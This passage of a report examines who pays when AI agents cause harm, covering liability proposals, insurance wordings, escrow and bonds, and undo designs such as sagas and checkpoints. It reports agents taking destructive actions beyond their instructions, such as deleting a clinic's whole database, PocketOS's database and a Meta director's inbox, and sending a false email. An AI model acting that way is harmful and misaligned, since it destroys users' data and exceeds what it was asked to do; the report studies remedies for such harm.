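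This would help a victim with technical evidence, but the industry has few agreed standards to compare an agent with. The Future of Life Institute's *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) suggests making developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, much as in the European directive, and dividing the cost among them according to how much each contributed to the harm. Neither proposal helps someone who cannot find out whose agent caused the harm.

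Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. The developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies, and other people may remove the safeguards. Critics fear that strict liability would stop companies from releasing such models, which small businesses and researchers use. Supporters can reply that a developer knows it will lose control of the model and should weigh that risk before releasing it.

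The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would hold the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release, including harm from modified versions. The AI LEAD Act would not hold the developer strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. That seems fair to the developer, but if the person who modified the model has no money, the victim will get nothing.

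One objection to strict liability is that it could leave the market to the largest developers, because a large company can absorb a $10 million judgment that would destroy a small one. Compulsory insurance would spread a small firm's risk, but the firm might struggle to afford the premiums.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would limit strict liability to frontier developers, exempt deployers and users, and void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. This protects the software company in the boiler case, but if the developer is bankrupt, victims have nobody else to claim from under the bill. The AI LEAD Act takes the opposite approach and could leave a five-person boiler firm to pay. A fund like the one for oil spills could pay the victim first and then try to recover the money from whichever responsible company still had some.

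## Insurance and money set aside in advance

A company can arrange in advance to pay for an accident, by buying insurance or by setting aside money that an injured customer may later claim. Insurers have begun to sell cover for AI agents, but some are removing AI from their ordinary policies. None appears to have announced a payment for something an agent did.

### From a loss to a payment

An invented case shows why policy wording matters. An eight-person IT consultancy manages the booking database of a chain of dental clinics. An employee tells an AI agent to remove duplicate entries, but the agent deletes the whole database, and no backup survives. The agent has a valid login, and no attacker is involved. The clinics spend $90,000 rebuilding their records, lose $60,000 in missed appointments, and demand the full $150,000 from the consultancy.

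The consultancy pays its insurers a premium to cover certain losses. When the consultancy reports the clinics' demand, an insurer looks for the trigger, the event that must happen before the policy pays. It also checks the exclusions, clauses that remove particular kinds of loss from cover. Then it subtracts the deductible, the part of each loss that the consultancy bears, and pays the rest up to a limit.

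Some policies set a much lower limit, called a sublimit, for losses involving AI. In Salangsang's example, $5 million of cyber insurance might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. At the same ratio, a $1 million policy would pay at most $100,000, and the consultancy would have to pay the other $50,000 itself.

Liability insurance also covers only what the policyholder legally owes, so a contract that caps the consultancy's liability to the clinics limits what they can get from its insurer too. If the cap were a year's fees of $2,400 and the policy had a $10,000 deductible, the insurer would pay nothing.

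Whether a policy covers a claim can also depend on timing. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, explains in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) that professional liability policies typically cover claims made during the policy period. Other policies cover accidents that happen during that period, even if the claim comes later. If the agent deletes the database in December and the clinics complain in January, after the consultancy has changed insurers, the new professional liability insurer would normally handle the claim, but it may refuse if the policy excludes mistakes made before a certain date.

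Insurers can also use a customer's answers on the application form to deny a claim, according to Zorz. A consultancy could lose its cover if it wrote on the form that a person approves every deletion but its agent never asked for approval.

### The same deletion under four policies

| Policy | What it usually covers | Likely response to the clinics' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Losses from a security failure, such as a break-in | Argued over, because nobody broke in |
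| Professional liability | Clients' claims over mistakes in the customer's work | Payment, unless the policy excludes AI |
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation | Refusal, because lost data is rarely property damage |
| Property | Physical damage to the customer's own buildings and equipment | Refusal, because the disks still work |

Cyber insurance pays for restoring systems and for income lost during an interruption, but most policies are written for security events, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance company Armilla, said in the article that the harder cases have "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use". The consultancy's agent and the one that deleted PocketOS's database both fit that description.

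Some insurers have added AI to their definition of a security failure, but this may not cover the consultancy's claim. Coalition (2024), a cyber insurer, extended its cover to events in which AI "caused a failure of computer systems' security". The consultancy could argue that a secure system would not have let an agent erase everything. The insurer could reply that the security worked as intended because the user had a valid password. Coalition now describes its policy more broadly, as covering "AI-specific events", but a court would interpret the policy itself rather than the marketing.

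Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, suits the case best because the clinics are clients complaining about the consultancy's work. If the policy doesn't mention AI, it shouldn't matter whether an employee or an agent ran the command. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that technology companies' errors and omissions policies often exclude AI systems built in-house or give them too little cover.

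The consultancy's general liability insurer would probably refuse to pay even without an AI exclusion, because American courts rarely treat lost data as property damage. Its property insurer would have even stronger grounds to refuse, since the data belonged to the clinics and no equipment broke. The clinics' own property insurer could also refuse because no equipment broke. The result would be different if an agent switched off a building's heating and a pipe burst, because that would be physical damage.

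Many property policies already address computer losses explicitly. After the destructive NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, insurers discovered that they might have to pay for cyberattacks under policies that never mentioned them. Leung and colleagues report that Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, then required clear wording in part of its property business that either covered or excluded such losses.

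### How insurers changed their wordings in 2026

Insurers use the term "silent" cover for a similar uncertainty about AI, where a policy neither expressly includes nor excludes the risk. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) warns that customers may discover a gap only when they make a claim. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risks may be in policies not designed for agents. AIUC sells insurance for agents, so it benefits from that conclusion, though researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and universities helped write its report.

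In January, American insurers gained standard exclusions they can add to general liability policies that don't mention AI. The exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording that many insurers use. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, removes cover for "'personal and advertising injury' arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'". It defines the technology as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including code. An agent built on a language model almost certainly meets this definition.

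A broader form, CG 40 47, also excludes bodily injury and property damage, according to *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a guide for builders by the law firm Cohen Seglias. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' association Big “I”, reported strong early interest from insurers.

These exclusions would hardly affect the dental clinics, because general liability insurance was unlikely to cover their loss anyway. They matter much more to the strangers in the boiler example. Personal and advertising injury normally includes defamation, so an insurer that had added CG 40 47 could refuse to pay the landlord's claim over the false email. It could also refuse the claim of a tenant who fell ill from the cold, because the illness is a bodily injury. A five-person firm may be unable to pay either claim itself.

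Some exclusions go further. According to TianPan.co (2026), brokers use the name "absolute AI" for clauses that remove cover whenever a claim stems from AI use or can be traced back to it. Read literally, such a clause might apply even if an employee deleted the clinics' database by hand on an agent's advice. Leung and colleagues report that in late 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley filed an absolute exclusion that applies to professional liability insurance, the policy the consultancy most needs. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that professional liability insurers were moving from policies that don't mention AI towards ones that either cover it explicitly or exclude it absolutely.

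Some AI exclusions are carelessly drafted. The Insurer's *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers exclusions* (2025) found that Frederick Mutual had defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Philadelphia Insurance defined generative AI as the content a tool produces, then withdrew the filing. Courts often read unclear exclusions in the customer's favour, so bad drafting could help the consultancy, though only after a dispute.

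Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mainly been clarifying how existing cover applies to agents rather than adding exclusions. In August, Claims Journal reported that Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing their policies and adapting the language for agents. QBE said its cyber policies would still pay if an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident, and Beazley said it was developing new cover. But if an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may not treat that as a cyber event. The consultancy would then have only its professional liability policy.

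*AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports that the insurance broker Lockton warned in November that autonomous transactions could also change pricing. Insurers have relied on people to catch mistakes, and that protection weakens when agents act faster than people can check.

### Policies written for AI failures

Munich Re, a large German insurer, has since 2018 sold a policy called aiSure that backs a guarantee an AI vendor gives its customers. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the policy pays if the model's accuracy drops below an agreed threshold or its outputs are discriminatory.

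Insurance that backs a vendor's performance guarantee suits a model that reads medical scans or detects fraud, because somebody can count the errors, but it is less suited to an agent's rare disasters. If a vendor guarantees that its agent will complete 99% of jobs correctly, and the agent ruins one job in 1,000, the success rate is 99.9%. The vendor has kept its promise and the insurer owes nothing, even if the agent ruined that one job by deleting the clinics' database.

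Armilla launched a liability policy backed by Lloyd's insurers in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Leung and colleagues associate the policy especially with hallucinations (false outputs that a model presents as fact), but it also covers other AI errors. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that Armilla uses more than 500 evaluations of AI systems as the basis for judging and pricing risks.

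AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover for harm caused by AI agents and ties that cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) describes this combination of standards, audits and insurance in an article on the company's launch. AIUC has a reason to make the audit strict, since it pays if a certified agent causes a loss, but also a reason to make it lenient, since it earns premiums only from companies that pass.

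The most relevant product for a business as small as the consultancy may be the AI liability policy that HSB, a Munich Re company, launched for small firms in March 2026. A firm of that size might not be able to afford the audit required for a policy with a $50 million limit.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 461 combinations on which insurers had taken a visible position, insurers offered cover in 52.7%, were silent in 27.5% and excluded the threat in 19.7%. AIUC's public materials offered cover for 44 of the 55 threats, and Munich Re's for 12. These figures come mostly from insurers' advertising. A product counted as covering hallucinations if its website said so, so the comparison overstates how often an insurer would pay.

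Records of paid claims would be a better guide, but there appear to be no public ones for agents. Rosanes reports that the broker Gallagher found in 2026 that one in five insurance professionals had customers with AI-related losses. That figure covers any kind of AI and doesn't show whether anyone received a payment.

### Why insurers struggle to price agents

Insurers have few past claims involving AI agents, compared with millions of car accidents, and the agents in those claims may already be obsolete. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the summary of the AIUC report, argues that incidents are becoming more severe because agents' capabilities are growing faster than their reliability. Past claims may therefore be a poor guide to future losses.

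Individual incidents are also hard to explain. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* cites an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, and the agent might behave differently if given the same task again. An insurer cannot easily tell whether such a loss came from a rare accident, a careless user or a flaw that will soon produce more claims.

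The largest problem is that many customers depend on the same few models. An insurer that covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $150,000 loss in a year, can expect ten claims. To pay those claims, it needs $1,500 from each business, plus enough to cover its own costs and profit.

| | Failures are independent | One model failure hits everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1% for each customer | 1% for all customers together |
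| Average yearly claims | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| A bad year | 20 claims, or $3 million | 1,000 claims, or $150 million |

If failures are independent, the insurer will receive more than 20 claims less than once every 500 years on average, so a modest reserve is enough. If a faulty update can affect everyone at once, the average cost is the same, but a bad year costs 100 times the premiums. The insurer then has to hold far more in reserve, charge more, or exclude such events.

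Some insurers already exclude losses that hit many customers at once when one model fails, according to Salangsang, and Claims Journal reports that others are discussing it. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses of many insurers' customers from one model's failure. Such an exclusion protects the insurer's ability to pay ordinary claims. But it also means that a clinic insured against its own agent's failure could have no cover if a thousand other agents failed on the same day.

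Developers have a similar problem. In October, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic had warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance had also not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a loss unrelated to agents.

### Escrow, collateral and bonds

With insurance, the victim has to wait for an insurer to accept a claim. The alternative is to set money aside for each task before the agent starts. Escrow and delayed settlement hold back the seller's payment until the buyer has checked the result. Collateral is money or property that one side gives up if it fails to meet its obligations, and a bond is a sum that the company or a guarantor commits for the same purpose.

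*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that other industries have long used these arrangements. Builders provide performance bonds in case they don't finish a project, and online marketplaces hold buyers' payments in escrow. Several researchers want to automate this for agents with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold money and release it under fixed conditions. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes releasing payment when the working agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has completed the task. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents exceeding their limits should lose the escrowed payment plus a penalty, but leaves the detailed design to later work.

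Escrow on its own protects little more than the fee. If the clinics held back the consultancy's $200 monthly payment until they had checked the agent's work, they would save $200 of their $150,000 loss. Proof that an agent completed its task also doesn't rule out harm to others. The boiler firm's agent might have produced a tidy customer list while harming other people.

### One currency exchange under the Agentic Risk Standard

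Hua and colleagues designed the Agentic Risk Standard for tasks in which a user must hand over money before seeing the result. The standard adds an underwriter, a company that judges the risk and promises to cover it. In their example, a user wants an agent to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars.

1. Andy offers a fee of $0.50. The company running the agent asks for $2, and both sides sign an agreement on that price.
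2. Andy puts the $2 into escrow.
3. The underwriter agrees to cover the exchange for a $0.20 premium, provided that the company posts $1 as collateral. Andy pays the premium and the company locks up the $1.
4. Andy approves the release of the $10, and the agent exchanges it through a bank.
5. The company submits the bank's receipt, and an evaluator compares it with the signed agreement.

If the exchange succeeds, the company gets its $2 fee and its collateral back. If the agent loses the whole $10 in a way the agreement covers, Andy gets the fee back and claims the $10. In the simplest version of the rules, $1 of that comes from the company's collateral and the underwriter pays the other $9.

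| Party | If the exchange succeeds | If the agent loses the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Andy | Pays $2.20 and gets the Canadian dollars | Loses the $0.20 premium |
| The company running the agent | Earns $2 | Loses $1 |
| The underwriter | Earns $0.20 | Loses $8.80 |

Andy only has to prove that the result broke the agreement, not that anyone was careless. This is a large improvement on the stablecoin payments described earlier, which nobody has a right to reverse. If Andy declines the premium or the company refuses to post collateral, Andy can still go ahead by expressly accepting the whole risk.

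The underwriter's position is riskier. A $0.20 premium covers a $9 payout only if fewer than one exchange in 45 fails. Hua and colleagues tested the pricing by simulating 5,000 transactions with an invented average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew every risk exactly and charged only the expected cost, users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. Adding 10% to the premium kept the underwriter solvent. Doubling the premium reduced the share of transactions that were insured from about 45% to 13%, and users' losses then fell by only 24%.

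When the simulated underwriter missed every real risk, it charged nothing and 82% of users took the cover. It lost far more than in any well-priced version of the simulation. Popular, cheap cover can therefore be a warning sign, because an underwriter that runs out of money can't keep its promise to Andy.

The standard works best when the possible loss is a known sum, such as $10, but nobody can say in advance what a deleted database or a false accusation will cost. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that harms such as defamation have no agreed price, and they consider measuring risk harder than moving the money.

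### A bond for a deletion

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a scheme that covers deleted data. Before an agent may change a database, its operator must agree to a contract that specifies the data the agent may touch, the method of restoring it, the losses covered and the formula for payment. For one kind of database change, the operator locks up a $10,000 bond, and each claim can pay at most $1,000.

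If the agent deletes too much, the system first restores what data it can, then pays only for the rows still missing and the time the database was unavailable. At invented rates of $2 a row and $5 a minute, 150 missing rows and 40 minutes of downtime would produce a payment of $500. With 600 missing rows and the same downtime, the calculated amount would be $1,400, but the victim would receive only $1,000.

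How quickly a claim is paid depends on the evidence. If the database provider has signed a record of the deletion and the restoration, the claim succeeds automatically unless somebody challenges it within a set period. If the only record comes from the operator's own software, the claim goes to an arbitrator, which is slower. In the researchers' tests with real database software, the operator controlled all the records, so a real claim would have gone to an arbitrator.

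In simulations, the system reduced uncompensated harm by about half, compared with a system that only checked permissions and tried to restore data. In one set of results, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payments covered 1,198 units of the difference. The system prevented the other 1,332 by refusing to let the agent act without a workable repair plan, so the agent took fewer risky actions.

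An ordinary escrow company with the same rules achieved the same reduction. Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a blockchain because it prevents an operator from refusing to release the bond. Their price estimates vary widely, but at one assumed network price, a claim would cost $278 to settle, more than a quarter of the maximum payment. Losses rise to about five times their normal level if nobody checks for false claims.

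Bonds have the same weakness as insurance when many agents fail together. In the simulations, the $10,000 bond covered eight simultaneous failures but not 16. The system also excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation, so it could not help Hugging Face or the landlord.

The amounts are also small. A $1,000 payment would cover less than 1% of the clinics' loss. To promise them $150,000 with the same safety margin, the consultancy would have to lock up $1.5 million. Few eight-person firms have that much money, which is why most businesses instead buy insurance, where many customers share one reserve.

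### Should insurance be compulsory?

Many countries require drivers to buy insurance so that people they injure can collect even if the driver is poor. The same argument applies to companies that deploy AI agents. The $50 million AI company in the earlier example could pay its victims only ten cents per dollar of a $500 million loss. If the law required it to carry $50 million in insurance, they would receive 20 cents.

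Supporters also expect insurers to make agents safer. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, compared the company's audits to the crash tests that car insurers developed, according to Fortune. An insurer could charge less for an agent that has to ask before deleting anything. Leung and colleagues recommend that insurers look closely at agents that can read private data, receive material from untrusted sources and send messages outside the company, because an attacker can combine these abilities to steal data. Removing one of these abilities does more good than insuring an agent that has all three. Compulsory cover would extend insurers' checks to companies that would otherwise avoid them.

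Opponents can answer that a legal duty to buy insurance doesn't give insurers the data to price it. If insurers guess too high, small companies will pay for risks they don't create, or stop using agents. If they guess too low, they will lose money and leave the market, and companies won't be able to obey the law. A few insurers would also gain power over which agents a business may use, although nobody elected them and their audits are new.

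A duty to insure could also provide little protection. The consultancy might buy a policy that satisfies the law but excludes harm caused by AI, or limits coverage for it to $10,000. Lawmakers would have to set minimum terms of coverage as well as a minimum amount, and the dental clinics would need a policy that pays even when no attacker was involved.

Compulsory insurance helps when a defendant can't pay, but not when the victim has no legal claim. If the boiler firm doesn't owe its tenant the cost of the electric heaters, its insurer doesn't either. For the tenant to be compensated, lawmakers would also have to change the liability rules or require insurance that pays regardless of fault.

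A limited duty to insure seems more workable than a general one. The limited duty could require deployers whose agents can delete customers' data or spend their money to carry modest cover, perhaps enough for a loss like the clinics'. Insurers can handle losses of that size as long as they don't all happen at once.

Catastrophes need a different arrangement. GovAI suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens, and a mutual, which is an insurer that the developers would own together. Governments could pay for losses above a certain level. The report forecasts that insurers will be able to offer billions of dollars in explicit AI cover by 2030, but only if the industry shares data on incidents and claims.

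## Building agents so that their actions can be undone

The dental clinics needed $150,000 because an agent deleted their booking database and no backup survived. With a usable backup, they might have lost only an afternoon. Engineers are designing agents, and the systems agents act on, so that people can reverse a mistake instead of paying for it. These designs work fairly well for files, databases and server settings, but much less well for payments and messages, because by the time anyone tries to reverse the action, somebody else has the money or has read the message.

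### Copies, delays and compensating actions

The simplest method is to save a copy before the agent acts. The copy can be a snapshot or a checkpoint, which marks a step in the agent's work that people can return to. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a "rewind" function from the security company Rubrik that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC would leave critical jobs, such as updating a database, to an ordinary script, which can write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact steps to restore it.

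Soft deletion hides or moves an item instead of erasing it, as a desktop recycle bin does. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before erasing a volume. Soft deletion doesn't protect an item if the agent can also erase it permanently.

Staging delays an action until someone has had a chance to check it. IT Brew reports on a cleaning company whose agent files job reports and could overwrite a correct record, which might affect payouts. The consultant CJ Combs added a second agent that puts new records in temporary storage and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake. Email is easy to stage because the agent can leave it as a draft.

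Some actions take effect at once in another company's system, where nobody can simply restore an old copy. Engineers handle these with sagas, a pattern from the 1980s. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed it in *SAGAS* to stop long database transactions from holding up short ones. A saga splits a long transaction into a series of smaller ones that each take effect separately. If the series cannot finish, the database runs compensating transactions to amend what has already taken effect.

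*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to AI agents. Each step has a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for steps three, two and one, in that order. It works backward because later steps often depend on earlier ones, as a hotel booking depends on the date of the flight.

One example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with five bookings. If the agent books the outbound flight and the Berlin hotel but cannot get the train, the system cancels the hotel, then the flight. This makes the bookings consistent again, but if the airline keeps a $200 cancellation fee, the traveller has paid $200 for no trip.

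### Undoing a charge, an email and an overwritten record

The boiler firm's office assistant could also leave effects that an undo doesn't remove. At 10:00 it overwrites a customer's record, changing "annual contract, paid" to "no contract". It charges her $400 for a recent visit, then emails her that her contract has lapsed. At 11:00 a colleague adds a note to the same record saying that her boiler needs a new safety valve. At noon the owner discovers the mistake and starts a saga-style undo.

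| What the agent did, latest first | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed the customer | Send a correction | She has read the first email and may have hired another firm. |
| Charged $400 | Refund $400 | The payment company keeps a $12 fee for the original charge, and nobody has agreed to pay it. |
| Overwrote the record | Put back the version from before 10:00 | The colleague's note about the valve disappears. |

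The log would show three successful compensating actions, but the firm would still be $12 poorer, the customer might be gone, and the next engineer might arrive without the valve. The missing valve would be a new harm caused by the undo itself.

Staging would have left much less to repair. The assistant could have saved the old record, reserved the $400 on the customer's card without collecting it, and left the email as a draft. At noon the owner could have released the reservation and deleted the draft. But somebody has to check the drafts, and customers who really owe money hear about it later.

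An agent can also undo only part of its work. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, studied users who change their instructions while an agent is working. If undoing takes more work the further back the agent goes, the best point to return to is just before the first action that conflicts with the new instructions. In tests with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The boiler firm's agent merged duplicates correctly for an hour before it went wrong, so the firm could similarly keep that hour's work and undo only what came after.

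### What undo added in tests

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of AI agents that repairs faults in cloud services. Before each repair attempt, which may contain up to 20 commands, the system records the current state and scores its severity from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines. If the score is higher after the attempt, an undo agent uses a list of the changes to reverse them, starting with the most recent. Otherwise the changes stay. In one example, a faulty software update raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

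STRATUS blocks any action it cannot undo, or replaces it with one it can. For instance, if the repair agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to return to an earlier checkpoint. At each decision, the software saves a checkpoint containing the agent's working context (its instructions, messages and results so far) and the files it is working on. If the agent gets stuck, it can pick an earlier checkpoint. The software then restores the context and files together and adds a note on what went wrong.

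In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and list its test files, six of which were damaged on purpose. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. It used AgentRewind to return to the point before that command, kept the repairs it had finished, and ran the program correctly. An agent without AgentRewind tried to recreate the damaged files by hand. Its versions behaved correctly but did not match the originals, so it failed the task.

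Both groups removed parts of their systems to see which ones mattered.

| Share of tasks solved | STRATUS, 13 cloud faults | AgentRewind, 82 engineering tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.2% | 87.8% |
| New attempts without restoring the system or files | 23.1% | 43.9% |
| No undo | 15.4%, with a single attempt | 62.2%, with the agent continuing from where it is |

Agents that restored an earlier context but kept the changed files did worse than agents that never went back at all, presumably because they were working from an outdated picture of the files. Restoring files also helped agents that were already in trouble. Starting from the same 50 failed runs, agents with AgentRewind finished 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for agents without it.

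These figures measure finished tasks, not repaired harm. The cloud faults were simulated, and Chen and colleagues assume that only one agent makes changes at a time and that every undo restores the earlier state exactly. In a second set of tests, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight problems it was helped by simulated faults that disappeared after a restart. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it could bring back an overwritten customer file but could not reverse the $400 charge or unsend the email.

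The evidence for SagaLLM is thinner. Chang and Geng tested it on four planning problems, such as getting friends to a wedding after a road accident triples some journey times. One of the AI models they compared it with, DeepSeek R1, produced a plan in which a driver set off for an airport he had reached 20 minutes earlier. SagaLLM avoided such errors by keeping a log of completed actions that later plans could not change. Undoing an action also requires such a log, but the researchers made no real bookings and did not measure how often a cancellation or refund succeeded.

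### Charges that go through twice

A log can also be wrong about whether an action happened. Suppose the payment company charges the customer $400, but the connection fails before the confirmation reaches the boiler firm's agent. The agent gets an error and charges her again. The customer has now paid $800, but the agent's log shows one failed charge and one successful one. An undo based on that log would refund only $400.

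*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure in 2,880 pairs of runs. In each pair, an agent did the same task once normally and once with a confirmation missing. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Of the tasks they could do normally, they handled only 46.7% correctly when the confirmation was missing. Agents that simply tried again produced a duplicate charge, message or other effect in 53.3% of their runs.

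The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to a request so that the other system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. In the tests, this worked every time on the three of 12 tasks where the receiving system supported such keys. On six others, nothing stopped a repeated request from taking effect twice, and attaching a key made no difference.

The main tests used two small, older models, so a stronger agent might check whether the charge had gone through before repeating it. But Sah and colleagues found the same gap between ordinary work and recovery in two newer commercial models. Even a stronger agent could check only if the payment company let it look up the charge.

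### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tried to classify agents' tools by how far people can undo their effects. In their account, exact restoration has three requirements:

1. Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The person or agent doing the repair already has the power to put that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

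Railway's disaster backup of the PocketOS database met the first requirement, but Jer Crane could not restore it himself. The boiler firm's email fails the third requirement once the customer receives it, even if the firm could delete it from her inbox.

They derive five classes from these requirements and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. They applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

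| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent. | Act freely. | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can return exactly. | Act, then notify the user. | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost. | Ask, or stay within an approved budget. | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. | Ask every time. | 39 |
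| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect. | Never act without explicit permission. | 115 |

Most tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4, the least reversible class. The share of agents' changes that are irreversible may differ from 57%, because the count doesn't measure how often agents use each tool. Unknown tools also go into R4 by default.

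The class can change with the circumstances. A tool that writes to a database is in R4 because it might destroy anything. If the company first saves a copy of the old values, and nobody outside has seen the new ones, the same write can move to R1. The classification software checks that somebody has confirmed the copy, but it does not make the copy or test whether it works.

The ratings are uncertain. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings, about half, matched the original list. Sufi put 67 tools in a less reversible class and six in a more reversible one. The sample included 31 tools listed as restorable, but Sufi used that class only twice. Many disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it.

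The check was not independent, because AI had helped to draft the original list and Sufi approved an AI system's suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. Some suggestions were wrong, such as one that classed a browser search tool as harmless even though it could write to a file. The match rate therefore does not measure the accuracy of either set of ratings, but it does suggest that two companies could read the same definitions and still disagree about which actions their agents may take alone.

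### Restoring a file without erasing later work

The more useful part of Waghmare and Sufi's work is a series of recovery tests. They let an agent's tool change a text file, sometimes had another person edit the file afterward, and then tried three ways of undoing the tool's change.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Put back the whole saved file | Put it back only if nobody has edited it since | Merge the versions |
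|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases that person's work | Stops and keeps the current file | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the person's |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases that person's work | Stops and keeps the current file | Stops and keeps the current file |

Each method gave the same result on all four versions of the file. For the boiler firm, a merge would remove "no contract" and keep the note about the safety valve, as long as the two were in separate parts of the record. If the colleague had edited the same line as the agent, someone would have to decide what it should say.

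Git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code, has a standard command for undoing a saved change, and it worked in the ordinary case. If the agent had saved its change in the middle of a merge, however, the command brought back the files but lost the information that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had since saved another change, the command removed that change from the history instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. A check for later changes prevented this second problem.

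The tests with SQLite, a small database program, had a similar result. Deleting a table the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, but it also deleted any row someone had added to the table in the meantime. A test that only compared the database with the original would have counted this loss of data as a perfect recovery. A safer method reversed a change only if the value was still the one the agent had written.

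Even the effects of closing a browser tab varied by browser. Chromium and Firefox restored text typed into a simple form when the tab was reopened, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text from a more advanced editor.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, and ran them on their own computers with invented data. The tests show that certain undo methods can fail, but not how often they fail in practice. In every test, the other person finished editing before the undo began, but at a busy company someone could change the record while the system is restoring it.

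### Rollback of an agent's memory

Agents that remember earlier tasks may repeat an error even after the records are restored. If the boiler firm's agent has stored a note that the landlord doesn't pay, restoring the customer database will not remove that note, and the agent may send the same false email next month. Somebody has to correct the agent's memory and find the decisions that depended on the false note.

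Few researchers have worked on making agents' actions reversible. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27, about 6%, offered any way to roll back decisions based on it. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information was corrupted, or what resources recovery required.

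The survey does not cover the whole field, and one person assigned most of the labels while a second checked a sample. But Ding and colleagues searched for work on rollback, deletion and related subjects, so their selection probably overstates how common rollback is. The survey also dates from June 2026, before AgentRewind appeared.

### Should the law require undo?

The law could require companies to keep certain agent actions reversible for a fixed period. The best reason for such a duty is that it would make repair quick and cheap. Railway needed half an hour to restore the PocketOS database, while Moffatt waited more than a year for a small award. A firm that restores a record doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, find a defendant with money or argue about pure economic loss.

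Businesses would gain the most from actions that can be undone, because they can claim so little for lost data. People without any contract would gain too. If the boiler firm could reinstate its cancelled appointments the same morning, the tenant would have heating and wouldn't need to claim for electric heaters.

Whether keeping a protected copy is worth the money depends on how often agents cause losses that it would prevent. Suppose the copy costs $60 per customer per year and prevents a $150,000 loss. If one customer in 1,000 has such a loss each year, the copy saves an average of $150 per customer, well above its cost. If one in 10,000 does, it saves $15, a quarter of its cost.

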